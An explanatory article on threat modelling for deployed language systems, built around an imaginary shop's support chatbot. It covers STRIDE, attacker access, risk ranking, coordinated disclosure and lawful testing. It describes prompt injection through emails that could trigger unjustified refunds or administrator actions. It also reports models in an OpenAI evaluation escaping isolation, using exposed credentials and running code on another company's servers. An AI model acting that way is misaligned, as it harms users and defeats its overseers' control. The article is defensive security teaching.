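# Threat modelling for deployed language systems: finding, reporting and publishing vulnerabilities

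## What threat modelling means for a deployed language system

A deployed natural language processing (NLP) system is a language-processing model that outsiders can already use, together with the software, filters and tools around it. Examples include translation services, chat assistants, spam classifiers and the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which other companies' programs exchange text with a model. Threat modelling means writing down what in such a system needs protection, from whom, what attackers want, know and can do, and what resources they have, then acting on the result. Software engineers practised it long before chat assistants existed, and much of its vocabulary comes from operating systems and web servers. Most of that vocabulary still works for the software around a language model, but it works less well for the model itself because nobody wrote the model's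 behaviour line by line.

### One request from end to end

A shop's support chatbot, for example, might answer questions about products and look up orders. When a customer types a question into a web page, the page sends it to the shop's application, which checks who the customer is and how many requests that account has made. An input filter may scan the text for malicious content. The application then gives the model the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's question, and often documents or emails that a search has picked out as relevant. Adding these search results to the model's input is called retrieval-augmented generation.

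The model produces a reply. If the developer has connected tools, the reply may include a request to run one, such as an order lookup or a refund. The application runs the tool and returns the result to the model. An output filter checks the final text before the customer sees it. Logs record the input, the account that sent it and the output.

An attacker can get into this chain in several places. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) divides it into five layers: the user interface, the application, the model, the infrastructure that stores and processes data, and the outside sources the data comes from. A customer who types a hostile message attacks through the user interface. Someone else might never open the chat window and instead email the shop a complaint with instructions hidden in it. When the system retrieves the email, the model may treat the hidden text as an instruction,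 which is prompt injection. An attacker could also plant text on public web pages months before the request is made, hoping that a developer will train on it.

Few of these routes require a break-in. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), guidance for Microsoft's engineers, observed that many attacks on machine learning begin with legitimate access to an API. The risks also depend on where the model runs. According to *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review of threats to language systems, an attacker can query a model on the user's own device without limit and may be able to study its internals, while anyone who knows the address can reach a model on a remote server.

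### The four questions

Engineers often organise the work around four questions, usually credited to the security consultant Adam Shostack. The first is "What are we working on?" *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) rejects the common wording "what are we building?" because "building" invites a team to analyse the entire product, including finished parts that are hard to change. For the shop, a good answer is a diagram of the chain above, with a mark wherever text from strangers enters it. The narrower wording has a drawback here, because the shop's team works on the prompt and the tools while another company trained the model, and an attack can involve both. Shostack advises teams that own different parts of a product to handle their own parts and, ideally, to look for threats to the whole together.

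The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately loose, so that people who aren't security specialists can answer it without arguing over the definition of a threat. It also covers failures that no attacker caused. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) cites a case in which a man's Facebook post meaning "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them", which led to his arrest.

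Shostack then asks "What are we going to do about it?" and avoids the word "fix", because a team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. A team can legitimately decide not to build a feature. The shop might cap the size of refunds, take the refund tool away from the chatbot, or accept an occasional rude reply.

"Did we do a good job?" was originally a mechanical check on whether a diagram existed and whether anyone had filed the bugs. Shostack now uses it to cover effectiveness and efficiency, including whether later tests and incident reports turn up fewer problems. Of the four questions, this is the hardest to answer for a language system. *LLM in the Middle* describes testing every possible scenario as infeasible, so a test that finds no problems covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

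### STRIDE

Teams that want a more structured way to answer "What can go wrong?" often use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) set out the list for product teams at Microsoft, and the paper was not public for over a decade (Shostack + Associates, *20 Years of STRIDE*).

Kohnfelder and Garg distinguished three terms. A threat is a possible event, malicious or not, that would have an undesirable effect. A vulnerability is the characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the vulnerability. In the shop, the threat might be that a stranger reads a customer's orders. The vulnerability would be an order tool that never checks whose order it is fetching, and the attack would be a message that gets the model to call the tool with someone else's order number.

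| Category | Meaning in 1999 | Example in a language system | Example based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acting under a false identity | Someone with a stolen API key sends requests as the customer who owns it | *LLM in the Middle* |
| Tampering | Changing data without authority | Someone alters the documents that a chatbot retrieves, and its answers change with them | *LLM in the Middle* |
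| Repudiation | Doing something forbidden without leaving a trace | A user misuses the model and the operator has no adequate logs to prove it | *LLM in the Middle* |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patient data from its training set | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable or unusable | Inputs designed to consume as much computation as possible slow the service down | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
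| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights the user should not have | Text hidden in an email leads an assistant to take an administrator's action | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |

The categories from 1999 do not always fit language systems well. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classify jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, as elevation of privilege, which *LLM in the Middle* describes as unauthorised control of the model or of system resources. Kohnfelder and Garg had in mind a user who gains enough access to compromise the entire system, and someone who gets a chatbot to write a forbidden paragraph has not gained that access. The classification is much more convincing when the model can issue refunds or read other people's mail.

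Arguments of this sort probably matter less than they seem to. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* concedes that the scheme is not a rigorous classification and that its categories overlap a good deal. It is useful for reminding a team of things it might otherwise forget. The mistranslated greeting doesn't fit comfortably into any of the six categories, so there is reason to keep asking the open question as well.

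### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

The standard assumption in security is that the attacker knows how the system works. It comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. One of them was that only the key should have to stay secret, so that the rest of the system could fall into enemy hands without harm. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

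Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer should work as though the opponent already has the design, but doesn't have to publish it. This is practical because soldiers lose equipment, staff take bribes, and secrets shared by many people tend to get out. An army can replace a leaked key quickly, but replacing a leaked cipher design means replacing every machine and manual that uses it.

For the chatbot, that means assuming attackers know the system prompt and the filter's rules. An attacker who learns the refund limit can start looking for a way round it if it exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, but knowing it helps very little if the application's code enforces it. Passwords and API keys can still be treated as secrets, because the operator can change them.

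Companies keep commercial models behind APIs, which hides the weights, the numbers set by training. They do this partly to protect the integrity of the system, as Wallace and colleagues note, but a model that cost millions of dollars is much harder to replace than a key. Hiding the weights also gives limited protection. Wallace and colleagues imitated three commercial translation services through ordinary queries and used the imitations to find attacks on the originals.

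The analogy with ciphers is limited because a good cipher stays secure when everything but the key is public, and language systems have not reached that standard. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz accept that no current mitigation fully eliminates the risk of prompt injection. An operator therefore has some reason to keep the details of its filters secret, as long as it does not rely on them staying secret.

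### Three meanings of one term

People use "threat modelling" for three different things, and the differences affect what they can claim to have done.

"Threat modelling" can mean a document, more properly called the threat model, that sets out assets, attackers and assumptions. It can also mean the design activity that produces this document. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by a working group that includes Shostack, defines it in this second sense. It describes people analysing representations of a system, such as diagrams, to identify security and privacy concerns, and it treats documents as the record of what they learned. A team can do this at a whiteboard before the system exists.

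The remaining sense of threat modelling is the search for new attacks on a system that is already running. In their ethics statement, Wallace and colleagues equated threat modelling with exploring new vulnerabilities in models, and said they did not want to hand adversaries a recipe. Their stated aim was to "identify vulnerabilities in NLP systems in order to robustly patch them". Security engineers would more often call the search itself vulnerability research or security testing.

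The looser usage is defensible, since searching for attacks is a way of answering "What can go wrong?" by experiment, and Wallace and colleagues went on to address the next question by designing a partial defence. But they were outsiders who had not designed the translation services and could not see inside them or repair them. An outside researcher can find many attacks without stating whom the system needs protecting from, and a company's own team can finish a threat model without running any. Threat modelling has to rely more on the search for attacks with language models than with ordinary software, because a diagram shows where text flows but little about what the model will do with it.

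### Report, repair, publish

The usual way for an outsider to report a weakness is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the vendor is told before the public so that the weakness can be repaired first. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy, and describes the roles in disclosure. The finder identifies the vulnerability. A reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor, who created or maintains the product. Deployers must install the repair or take some other action. A coordinator helps when there are many vendors, or when a vendor and a reporter are in conflict.

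The basic disclosure sequence is report, repair, publish. CERT/CC's fuller version starts with discovery and adds a stage between report and repair, when the vendor or coordinator checks that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is. Deployment follows publication, when the people running the product apply the fix. Repair comes before publication because a public warning without a remedy can leave attackers better placed than defenders until a remedy arrives.

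Wallace and colleagues were both finders and reporters. They told Google, Bing and Systran about the vulnerabilities and sent them the proposed defence. Each company was both vendor and deployer of its own translation service, so it could make a change on its servers that reached every user without anyone installing anything. The shop's chatbot is more complicated because the shop deploys a model that another company maintains. A finder who sees only the replies may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the shop's prompt or in the underlying model.

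### Why a learned behaviour is hard to repair

Coordinated disclosure grew up around faults that a programmer can locate in the code. If the order tool lacks an access check, a developer finds the function, adds the check and writes a test that fails without the check and passes with it.

Training adjusts a model's weights together, over a huge body of text, so a learned behaviour has no single location in the model. A bad translation, or following an instruction it should have ignored, results from very many weights at once. In a blog post on threat modelling for AI, Microsoft contrasts the known code paths of traditional software with generative systems, which are probabilistic and take a highly complex range of inputs. The same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so confirming a report takes repeated trials. Ordinary software can often keep data and commands in separate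 channels, but a language model receives both as text. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* warns that the boundary between them blurs when a system can interpret natural language as instructions.

The obvious alternative is to go back to the training data. Marshall and colleagues told reviewers to ask whether they could trace a problem to the point where it entered the dataset, and whether they could retrain the affected model or roll back to an earlier version. Those are good questions, but if the model was trained on a large part of the public web, reviewers often won't be able to trace the problem. Retraining is also expensive and may disturb behaviour that was fine before.

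Defenders often leave the model unchanged and modify the system around it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz did this with a test chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customer emails. It was built on Llama-3-8b, a small model whose weights are public. They ran 50 adversarial prompts three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. They then stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around the email text to separate it from instructions, and the success rate fell to 15%. This result comes from one sandbox. Kerckhoffs's principle also calls for a trial with attackers who know about the markers, and they report no such trial.

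Security engineers distinguish a patch, which removes a vulnerability, from a mitigation, which makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. The markers are a mitigation, because the model itself still tends to follow instructions in an email. If another company builds on the same model without the markers, its system will have the same tendency.

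## Writing the threat model for a language API

The shop with the support chatbot can serve as a more detailed example here. The shop and all its figures are imaginary. It sells camping equipment in Britain, France and Germany and receives about 3,000 support emails a month. Its assistant reads the emails, translates messages between customers and the English-speaking staff, and can refund up to £50 without approval. The shop rents the model from a provider through an API.

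To write the threat model, the shop's team draws a diagram of how text moves through the system, lists what is worth protecting, and marks where strangers can get in. It then describes the people who might try, ranks what they could do, and gives each threat an owner and a test. Repeating these steps is useful because thinking about a particular attacker often reveals a path for text that the diagram left out.

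### Drawing the system

A data-flow diagram has boxes for programs, databases and people, and arrows for the data that moves between them. The team draws a trust boundary across every arrow where data passes from one party's control into another's. In the shop's diagram, boundaries separate the customer's browser from the shop's application, the public email system from the support inbox, and the application from the model provider. Manufacturers write the product descriptions that the assistant searches, so there is also a boundary between the manufacturers and the catalogue. A team that thinks of the catalogue as its own data may well miss it.

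The language model receives both the shop's instructions and the customer's email as text and does not enforce a boundary between them, so the threat model should not assume one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

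The useful trust boundary is therefore at the model's output. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, its request for a refund deserves no more trust than the email. The code that pays refunds should check the request as if the stranger had made it directly.

### What there is to protect

The obvious assets include the money that the refund tool can move and the customers' messages and order histories. The system prompt is also an asset if it contains anything the shop wants to keep private, and this one lists the discounts for trade customers. The compute budget is easier to forget. The provider charges for each request, so someone can cost the shop money just by sending the assistant many requests.

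The model's behaviour belongs on the list because the shop is responsible for what the assistant writes. The correctness of its output belongs there too, even when nobody is attacking. The shop sells gas stoves, and a translated warning that loses the word "not" could kill someone. Vassilev and colleagues exclude non-adversarial inaccuracy from their taxonomy, so a team that starts from a catalogue of attacks has to add such failures itself.

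The weights and the training data belong to the provider. The shop can't protect them, but it should still list them under the provider's name, because a change to the model can undo the shop's precautions. If the shop fine-tuned the model, meaning it continued the model's training, on its old support emails, those emails would become training data that an attacker might extract from the model, and the shop would have to protect them there too.

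### What each kind of access gives an attacker

Entry points are where an arrow crosses a boundary inwards. The shop's entry points are the chat window, the inbox, the catalogue and the key to the provider's API, which would work for anyone who stole it. The danger of an entry point depends a good deal on what the system returns.

A service that returns only a label reveals the least to an attacker. Suppose a spam filter scores a message at 0.97 and blocks anything above 0.5. The attacker changes a few words and the score falls to 0.80. If the filter returns only the word "spam", the attacker can't tell that the change helped. An attacker who sees the score can keep the change and try others to bring the score down towards 0.5.

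Real services differ a lot in how much they reveal to an attacker. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) describe a 2021 contest in which detectors of phishing pages returned a probability, and four teams disguised all ten phishing pages from all seven detectors. They also studied a commercial phishing detector that revealed far less. To learn anything, an attacker had to subscribe to the product, visit their own page, and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers of defence and typically can't tell which one stopped them. The outermost layer looks for automated behaviour, so it can cut off repeated queries before they reach a content classifier.

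Chat and translation services return text, which can contain things that a label can't, such as part of the system prompt or of another customer's order. The wording of a refusal can also hint at the rule behind it. Some APIs also return token probabilities, which the model assigns to the candidates for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. An attacker can use these probabilities to see that a refusal has become less likely before any attempt has succeeded, and someone copying the model learns more from each query.

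An attacker who has the weights can also compute a gradient, which shows in one calculation how small changes to the input would change the output. Without the weights, the attacker has to find this out by trial and error. Anyone can compute gradients for a model whose weights are published, so a firm that builds on such a model can't assume that attackers see only the model's replies.

Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and search systems compare them to find related documents. Someone who can get embeddings for their own text can adjust a document until its embedding is close to those of common questions, so that the search keeps returning it. Fine-tuning access is more powerful, because the customer supplies training examples and the provider adjusts a copy of the model to fit them. Vassilev and colleagues list fine-tuning among the ways to get round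 restrictions on a model's use. A provider that offers fine-tuning therefore needs to check the adjusted model as well as the prompts sent to it.

People without access to the API can still put text in the model's input through retrieved documents, including emails. Tools turn the model's output into actions, and when the application feeds a tool's results back to the model, hostile text in those results can affect later steps.

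The shop's assistant reads documents from strangers and has a tool that moves money, although its website makes it look like a text-only service. The team should record both capabilities, because the threat comes from their combination.

### Describing the attackers

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative systems, the goals are to make the service unavailable, make it produce wrong output, access private information, or get around restrictions on its use. Apruzzese and colleagues add the attacker's strategy and argue that threat models should include costs, including people's time. For the shop, each description needs to give the person's goal, what they know, what they can do, and their budget in money, messages and days.

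Researchers often shorten all this to "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge and "black-box" for one with little or none. These labels are too vague, as Apruzzese and colleagues found: in some papers a white-box attacker has the training data and in others doesn't, and in one a black-box attacker already has trained models for the same task. A specific description is safer, such as "can send 200 messages a day from one account, sees only the replies, and has read our help pages".

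The paying customer has an account and a real order, and may want a refund without returning the tent. This customer sees the replies and can try again with different wording, but the shop knows who they are and can close the account. The model provider's paying customer is a developer with an API key, who can send far more requests and may want text that the provider's rules forbid.

Someone who writes a document that the model will read doesn't need an account. Anyone can email the shop, and a manufacturer can put what it likes in a product description. These writers may never see what the model does with their text, so they often have to guess. But an attempt takes almost no money or effort, and the model can act on their text with the privileges of whoever is using the assistant. If a member of staff who can see every order asks for a summary of the inbox, the model that reads a hostile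 email there can see every order too.

Someone who runs the Wi-Fi in a café can watch traffic between a customer and the shop. Encryption hides the words but not the timing or size of the packets, which can give hints about the conversation. This network observer sends nothing to the shop, so the shop's logs contain no trace of the attack.

A competitor may be the provider's most serious attacker, because it can send ordinary-looking queries and train an imitation model on the answers. This would do the shop little harm, since it doesn't own the model. A rival retailer would probably be more interested in the trade discounts in the shop's system prompt.

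### What the ready-made lists catch

A team working only from imagination will forget some threats, and several organisations publish lists that help. These lists were written for different purposes and have different gaps.

| Aid | What it helps a team catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | Attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge; attacks during training as well as in use | Ordinary attacks on servers and accounts; failures without an attacker; how much risk to accept |
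| Microsoft's guidance of 2019 | Training data of doubtful origin; harm done through legitimate access to an API | Assistants that read email and call tools, which came later |
| STRIDE-AI | Threats in each layer, from the user interface to outside data | Attackers' motives and budgets, which the six STRIDE categories leave out |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques that attackers have used or researchers have demonstrated | Techniques that nobody has recorded; anything peculiar to one firm |
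| OWASP's 2026 list | Common risks in applications built on language models | Risks outside its ten headings; a separate heading for model theft |

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. It is most useful once the team has a threat in mind and wants to know how people have carried out similar attacks.

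Application developers are most likely to encounter the list published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) released the current *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August and mapped its risks to NIST and ATLAS. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection still ranks first, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Supplier risks come fourth and poisoned data or models fifth. The other five, in order, are uncontrolled use of computing resources, false or misleading output, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in how a system stores and searches embeddings, and improper output handling.

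Excessive agency means giving a model more power to act than its job requires, and the shop's refund tool belongs under this heading. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, it rose to third in 2026 as developers connected more tools to their models. OWASP also renamed "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure" to cover anything an attacker can read back that wasn't meant for users. A separate OWASP list from December 2025 covers agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, and includes risks such as an attacker taking over the agent's goal.

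OWASP dropped model theft as a category in 2025, and Real Python reports that the 2026 edition kept the same ten categories. This hardly matters for the shop, but a company that sells access to its own model and works down the list could easily forget that the competitor might steal it. The order can also mislead. Improper output handling comes last, but a firm that runs the model's output as code without checking it should probably put that risk first.

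### How strong an attacker to assume

Research papers are another source of attackers for a threat model, but many of the attackers in them have more access than real ones get. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues tried to measure the difference in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI in industry answered some or all of an anonymous 43-question survey. The researchers asked each respondent what outsiders could see and change in one of their projects, then compared the answers with what research papers on six well-known attacks assume.

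Each of the six attacks was possible against some of the systems. About a third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders send queries and see the outputs, but gave no access to the weights or training data. A quarter gave outsiders no access. Only 4.1% gave access to both the inputs and the weights, which a white-box attack on a finished model requires. Training data was publicly accessible in 6.6% of cases, though some teams with closed datasets had collected much of their data from public sources, where an attacker might have altered it first.

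The number of queries also differed between research and practice. Of the eleven papers on black-box evasion (altering an input so that a model misjudges it) in Grosse and colleagues' comparison, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. About 15% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about the same share set no limit. The researchers conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker.

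That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the query figures support. An attack that needs 1,000 queries works just as well against a service that allows a million. In total, about 24% of all respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, which is more than half of those who allowed any. A commercial language API sells queries, so it belongs with the services that allow many. The survey also left out people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT, and much of it concerns smaller models for other tasks, so it is better evidence about industrial machine learning in general than about firms like the shop.

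Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between respondents' knowledge of security and the access they gave outsiders. They suggest that business models or the application may determine access instead. If so, the person who can reduce access may work in sales or product management, and the threat model should name that person as the owner.

Apruzzese and colleagues make a different complaint, that real attackers rarely need the sophisticated methods in the literature. They looked at records from July 2022, when the commercial phishing detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had 100 that might have been deliberate attempts at evasion. They found company names in unusual styles (25 pages), blurred logos (23) and cropped images (20), along with other tricks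 that phishers have used for decades. They found no sign that attackers had used gradients, though they accept that the pages alone couldn't rule it out.

However, the sample came from pages that the detector was unsure about, so a page that fooled it completely would never have reached the analysts. The study shows that low-effort tricks are common and often work, but it can't show how often high-effort ones succeed.

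The number of queries, the usual measure of an attacker's budget, is a poor guide to the skill and time behind an attack, as the phishing contest shows. The winners, a team of two specialists, used 320 queries and submitted their last entry on day 42. The third-place entrant, who worked alone, used 608 queries but had finished by day 12. The 42 days overstate the winners' work, because they spent some of that time waiting to see how others scored. When Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none of the measurements included human effort.

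The case for assuming a strong attacker is that attackers' current behaviour is a poor guide to their future behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues call the assumptions behind white-box attacks very strong, and say the main reason to analyse such attacks is to test systems against the worst case and evaluate possible defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives a well-known machine-learning example of what happens without that assumption. It examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Some made the standard gradient-based attacks fail without making the model much safer, and attacks adapted to the defences got past seven of the nine.

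Attackers without gradients may also do better than the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would run much the same search as one with gradients, trying changes at random and keeping the best. This probably takes more attempts, but they are easy to make against a service with no query limit.

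The two positions conflict less once the team separates ranking a threat from testing a defence. To rank a threat, the team should ask who would really bother to carry it out and what it would cost them. To test a defence, it should apply Kerckhoffs's principle and assume the attacker knows the defences. Assuming a strong attacker doesn't oblige the shop to buy a stronger model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that many threats don't justify the cost of making a model robust, either because an attack is unlikely or because a better remedy exists outside the model. It also identifies cases in which robustness is necessary. The refund threat seems to have a better remedy outside the model, since ordinary code can limit what the tool pays.

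### Ranking the threats and finishing the table

Grosse and colleagues describe attackers and defenders as weighing costs against benefits. An attack is worth trying when the gain multiplied by the chance of success exceeds the cost. Suppose one hostile email in a hundred wins a £40 refund, and each takes ten pence worth of somebody's time to write. The expected gain is 40 pence per email, so the attacker profits and will keep going. If the shop's code pays refunds only to the card that bought the goods, a stranger gains nothing, even though the model is just as easy to fool. A real customer can still profit, but only up to the value of the order.

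The defender compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it prevents. The shop's team estimated how many times a month each threat would occur without precautions, then multiplied that by the damage each time. A frequency of 0.01 means once in a hundred months. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Threat | Attacker, access and budget | Expected loss per month | Response | Owner | Test |
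|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation loses a safety warning for a gas stove | No attacker | 0.01 × £200,000 = £2,000 | People translate the warnings in advance, and the assistant links to them | Product safety manager | Ask about every stove in each language; every answer must link to the right warning |
| Chat reveals another customer's order | Customer with an account, who sees replies and has a free evening | 0.05 × £20,000 = £1,000 | The order tool takes the customer's identity from the login, never from the model | Application developer | Request another account's order by number; the tool must refuse every time |
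| Text in an email triggers an unjustified refund | Anyone with an email address, at pennies per attempt; may not see the reply | 20 × £40 = £800 | Code pays only the original card, once per order; staff approve refunds that start from an email | Payments developer | Testers who know the rules send 300 hostile emails to a copy of the system; no payment may go out without approval |
| Automated chats run up the provider's bill | Vandal with a script and several accounts | 0.2 × £1,500 = £300 | Spending limits for each account and for the whole shop | Operations manager | Simulate heavy traffic; the service must stop at the limit |
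| Assistant reveals trade discounts | Rival retailer with text-only access and a few hundred messages | 0.1 × £2,000 = £200 | Remove the discounts from the system prompt | Sales manager | Search every prompt for discount figures before each release |
| Customer gets the assistant to write abuse and posts it online | Customer with an account and some patience | 1 × £100 = £100 | Accept the risk, with the provider's filter switched on | Support manager | Review 200 replies a month; reconsider if more than two are abusive |
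| Observer works out the subject of a chat | Café Wi-Fi operator, who sees packet sizes and times | 0.01 × £5,000 = £50 | Ask the provider what protection it offers; accept the rest | Security lead | Record 50 test chats and have a colleague guess their subjects from the traffic |

The estimates for rare events are very uncertain. If the stove accident is ten times less likely than the team thought, its expected loss falls from £2,000 to £200 and it drops from first place to a tie for fourth. Few people would be comfortable treating a possible death as equal to a leaked discount, so the team might reasonably keep the accident at the top regardless of its expected loss. Writing the estimates down still helps, because the team can correct them as incidents come in. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept because that depends so heavily on the application, so somebody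 with authority over the shop's money has to decide.

### A missing attacker and a threat with no test

If the shop's first draft had only one attacker, the customer with an account, the application would limit messages per account, log who sent what, and close the accounts of people who misbehaved. None of this would affect someone who has never bought anything and emails the support inbox. That person has no account to limit or close, and the assistant would still read the message.

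The omission is easy to make because the people who build a service tend to think of its users, and the author of an email isn't using the assistant. To find it, the team can follow every arrow that leads into the model and ask who can write the text it carries. In the shop, this also identifies the manufacturers. A false claim in a product description could reach customers in three languages under the shop's name. The finished table still has no row for this risk.

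A threat without a test is harder to spot because its row looks complete. The draft might list prompt injection through email, with the response "the system prompt tells the model to ignore instructions in emails" and the AI team as owner. Nobody has checked whether the instruction works, and no specific person is responsible for checking. The response "monitor for attacks" is also untested until someone sends a harmless imitation of an attack and checks whether it triggers an alert.

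A usable test specifies the version of the system, the number of attempts, what the tester knows and what counts as a failure. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, a common rule of thumb is that the true failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 hostile emails without a wrongful payment, the rate could still be about 1% for emails of the same kind, and the rule doesn't cover different kinds that an attacker might invent. The order tool's test can be much more conclusive because the check is in ordinary code and behaves the same way each time. The refund and translation tests depend on the model, so the team has to rerun them whenever the provider changes it.

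## Testing a live service lawfully and without harming users

The shop's own team can test a copy of the system, but an outsider usually has only the live service, where a test shares servers, logs and sometimes an inbox with real customers. Suppose a university researcher suspects that the shop's assistant will tell one customer about another's order. She has several things to settle before she sends the first message, because she can't undo some mistakes.

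### Before the first query

She needs written permission from the shop, or a published testing policy that covers her planned tests. Either one should list the systems she may and may not touch. Otherwise the shop can't tell her from a thief. The shop can give permission only for what it controls. It can let her question the assistant, but it can't authorise an attack on the model provider's servers or on the company that hosts its email. For example, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), OpenAI requires anyone testing MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, to comply with the terms of any third parties involved.

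To look for the leak, she opens two accounts, places a small order from each, and uses one account to ask about the other's order. If she used a stranger's order number instead, a successful test would itself breach that person's privacy. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that OpenAI's safety bounty similarly requires any "victim" account to be the tester's own test account. The name and address on the second account should be made up, and odd enough that she'll recognise them if they turn up somewhere unexpected.

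A query budget limits how many messages she'll send and how fast. Without one, a script left running overnight could run up the shop's bill with the model provider or slow the chat down for customers, much as the vandal in the threat model would. But too small a budget makes it hard to tell how often an attack works, because a model's replies vary. OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the behaviour is reproducible at least half the time. Twelve successes in 20 attempts appears to meet that threshold, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 36% to 81%. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, it would run from about 50% to 70%.

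A tester also has to decide in advance when to stop. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that testers who come across other people's data should stop, report it immediately and delete all copies. Without a rule like this, someone who has found one way in may well look for another. Bounty payments can encourage this when they reward evidence of a bug's impact, because the easiest way to demonstrate impact is often to go further into the system. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI introduced a multiplier for high-quality reports and told researchers that a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers, partly by demonstrating a bug's impact.

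A stopping rule is harder to keep when software does the testing. During an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, models got round the restrictions meant to isolate them from the internet. They found exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on its servers, according to Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*. A tester who uses an AI agent should therefore block its access to everything out of scope rather than rely on instructions in its prompt. Because isolation failed in OpenAI's case, somebody should also watch the agent and be able to switch it off.

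Personal data can appear even in a careful test. The assistant might answer a question about the researcher's own orders with someone else's address. She needs to keep enough evidence for the shop to find the fault, but that doesn't include the address. The time of the message and her account name will often be enough, because the shop can find the rest in its logs. If she keeps the full transcript, she may take on duties under data protection law, and anyone who steals her laptop could get the address.

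Her notes also contain working attacks on a system that nobody has fixed yet. If she stores them in a shared university folder, people who never agreed to keep them secret will have access to them, so she should encrypt them, limit who can open them and set a date to delete them. If she pastes the transcripts into another company's chat assistant for analysis, that company also receives her findings.

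A named contact at the shop helps the tester during the test as well as after it. If her messages set off an alarm, the contact can confirm that she has permission, and if she breaks something at midnight, she knows whom to call. Without a contact, an urgent report may sit in a general inbox all weekend.

### Legal exposure

The vendor's terms of service are a contract, and Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of popular systems prohibited much of the research that had exposed those systems' weaknesses, including jailbreaking. The most likely penalty is a closed account. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so it's hard to judge how justified the suspensions were.

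In one case, an artist found that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars, and its blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

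In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what is authorised, and it allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. It is unclear how the Act applies to someone who types a hostile prompt into a chat window that she is allowed to use. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people who are allowed to look up information don't exceed their authorised access by doing so for a forbidden purpose. The ruling helps a tester who has only broken a rule about use, but it helps much less if her prompt makes the assistant fetch an order that her account isn't authorised to access.

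The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. It defines this as testing done solely to investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to promote security or safety. Testing for racist answers or bad medical advice may not qualify, because these aren't obviously security flaws. Companies can still sue, and the department could withdraw the policy. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a guarantee against prosecution may need legislation.

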